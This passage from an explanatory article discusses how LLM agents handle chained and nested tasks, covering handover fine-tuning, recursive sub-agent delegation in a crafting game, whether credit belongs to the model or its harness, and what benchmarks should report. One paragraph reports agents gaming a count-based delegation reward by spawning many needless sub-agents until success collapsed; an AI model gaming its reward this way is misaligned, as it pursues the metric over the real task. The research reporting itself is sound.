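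A different kind of training raised that model's average to 58.5. The researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark and work out a program for solving it. They then fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on about 9,500 records of synthetic tasks, mostly solved by following those programs. The resulting model, RLM-27B, used a third as many turns. But Claude Opus 5.5 had worked out how to divide each kind of task, so the higher score is weaker evidence that RLM-27B could find a new division itself.

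#### Four tasks in a row

One of their experiments does involve a chain of four tasks. The agent had two attempts at each, and a correct answer unlocked the next task. As in ArbiGraph, the agent did not have to use an earlier answer to work out a later one.

RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the tasks when they came one at a time. If its errors were independent, it should have completed at least 90% of the four-task chains. It completed 55.2% when it worked through all four tasks in the same main context, a composition gap of about 35 percentage points. Instructing it to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh call after each success lowered the completion rate to 47.2%. After fine-tuning on examples of such handovers, the model completed 77.5%, which reduced the gap to 13 points.

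A fresh context therefore helped only after the model had learned to use it. The same fine-tuning did not help the original Qwen3.8-27B, which completed 19.3% of chains in one context but 9.9% after learning to hand tasks over. Before this fine-tuning, it had solved only 58% of the individual tasks.

### Learning when to delegate

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) let an agent start sub-agents, which are copies of the same model with fresh contexts and can start sub-agents of their own. The model decides whether to delegate, what to ask for, and whether to run sub-agents one after another or at the same time. They trained the agents at every level, not just the main one.

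Each agent receives its own reward:

reward = own success + λ × share of its sub-agents that succeeded

The number λ sets the size of the bonus for good delegation. If λ is 0.4 and an agent succeeds with the help of two sub-agents, one of which fails, its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.2. The researchers also tried basing the bonus on the number of successful sub-agents instead of the share. Agents then started many sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and their success rate eventually collapsed.

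The main test is a crafting game, in which an agent makes an item from ingredients that it may first have to make from other ingredients. These ingredients form a tree, and its depth sets the difficulty. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on items of depth 4 to 6 and set λ to zero, because the model already delegated sometimes. They compared the trained model with a single agent trained on the same items.

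| | Depth 2–3 | Depth 4–6 (trained) | Depth 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 97% | 87% | 20% |
| Agent with sub-agents | 100% | 98% | 88% |

This is better evidence of depth extrapolation than the experiments with longer texts, because the model chose its own splits and, on the hardest items, nested sub-agents more than six levels deep, the maximum allowed in training. The single agent's context could hold every task in full, so space was not its main problem in this comparison. With a much smaller context, it solved none of the hardest items, while the agent with sub-agents still solved 88%.

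The game suits delegation unusually well because making an ingredient is a smaller version of making the final item, so a sub-agent soon reaches a depth that training covered. But Gandhi and colleagues note that real tasks often divide into different kinds of work, such as searching and debugging. Deeper items also take more steps, so the test does not separate the effect of depth from the effect of length.

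The training signal also differed, because the game can check whether each sub-agent made its item. This gives the model much more feedback than a single success or failure at the end. In a shorter training run, the success rate was 89% when sub-agents received their own rewards and 79% when they all received the main agent's reward. The extra feedback may account for part of the gap between the two kinds of agent.

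Delegation also increased the number of steps but reduced the running time. On the hardest items that both kinds of agent solved, the agent with sub-agents took 694 steps instead of 252 but finished in 73 seconds instead of 180, because many sub-agents worked at the same time. They cannot do this on a chain, where each part depends on the one before. On DeepDive, a set of web research questions whose parts depend on each other, the agent with sub-agents took about 18 times as long as the single agent on the questions both answered. It got 40% right, compared with 24%, but with only 50 questions, this difference could be due to chance.

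### Whether the success belongs to the model or the system

One view is that the success comes from the harness. In the nested function calls, no model call had to combine two functions. A short program put the calls in order, and it would do so at any depth. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument applies almost unchanged, with the harness as the symbolic system that explains the behaviour. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab describe harnesses as a symbolic layer on top of the model.

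A developer who moves a model to another harness cannot assume that it will perform as well. When Zhang and colleagues ran the same Qwen3-8B model on 300 real software problems, it solved 1.7% in one harness and 6.4% in another.

The opposing view is that an agent consists of a model and its harness, so its success should count like any other. People also write down intermediate results in long calculations, and we still credit them with the arithmetic. Gandhi and colleagues argue that developers should train models to use the software around them instead of only designing that software around the models. If a model decides where to divide a task, what each part needs to know and how to combine the results, it is doing much of what a test of composition is meant to measure.

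The comparison of four set-ups partly supports both views. The RLM harness was the same before and after training, so the rise from 22 to 68 came from a change in the model. But the base model gained almost nothing from training on the same tasks, so the change was useful only with a suitable harness.

The second view is convincing when the model decides how to divide the task, as in the crafting game. It is much weaker when a program reads the nesting structure and divides the task. In that case, a high score on deep tasks shows that the system handles depth and that the model can do single steps reliably.

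### Comparisons a benchmark should report

A benchmark can tell these cases apart by giving the same model the same nested tasks in four conditions. In the first, the model answers in one call without written reasoning. In the second, it still has one call but can write out its steps. In the third, a program divides the task and gives each part to a fresh call. In the fourth, the model has to divide the task itself.

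If written reasoning in one call works as well as the program's split, using fresh contexts adds nothing. If the model does well with the program's split but poorly with its own, it can solve the parts but has trouble dividing the task. Zhang and colleagues' function experiment includes the first and third conditions, and the crafting game includes the second and fourth.

When researchers train the model, they should report scores before and after training, both with and without the harness. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether an improvement came from the training, the harness or the combination. Calculating the composition gap also requires accuracy on the separate subtasks.

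An agent that starts hundreds of calls may do better than a single agent simply because it uses more computation, so the single agent should be allowed a similar number of tokens, for example for repeated attempts. Reports should include the number of calls, the number of tokens and the time taken.

Benchmark results should include the greatest depth that any single call had to handle, alongside the greatest depth in training. If a system uses a model trained to depth eight and solves a depth-40 plan in calls of depth eight, the system has gone far beyond the training depth without any single call exceeding it.
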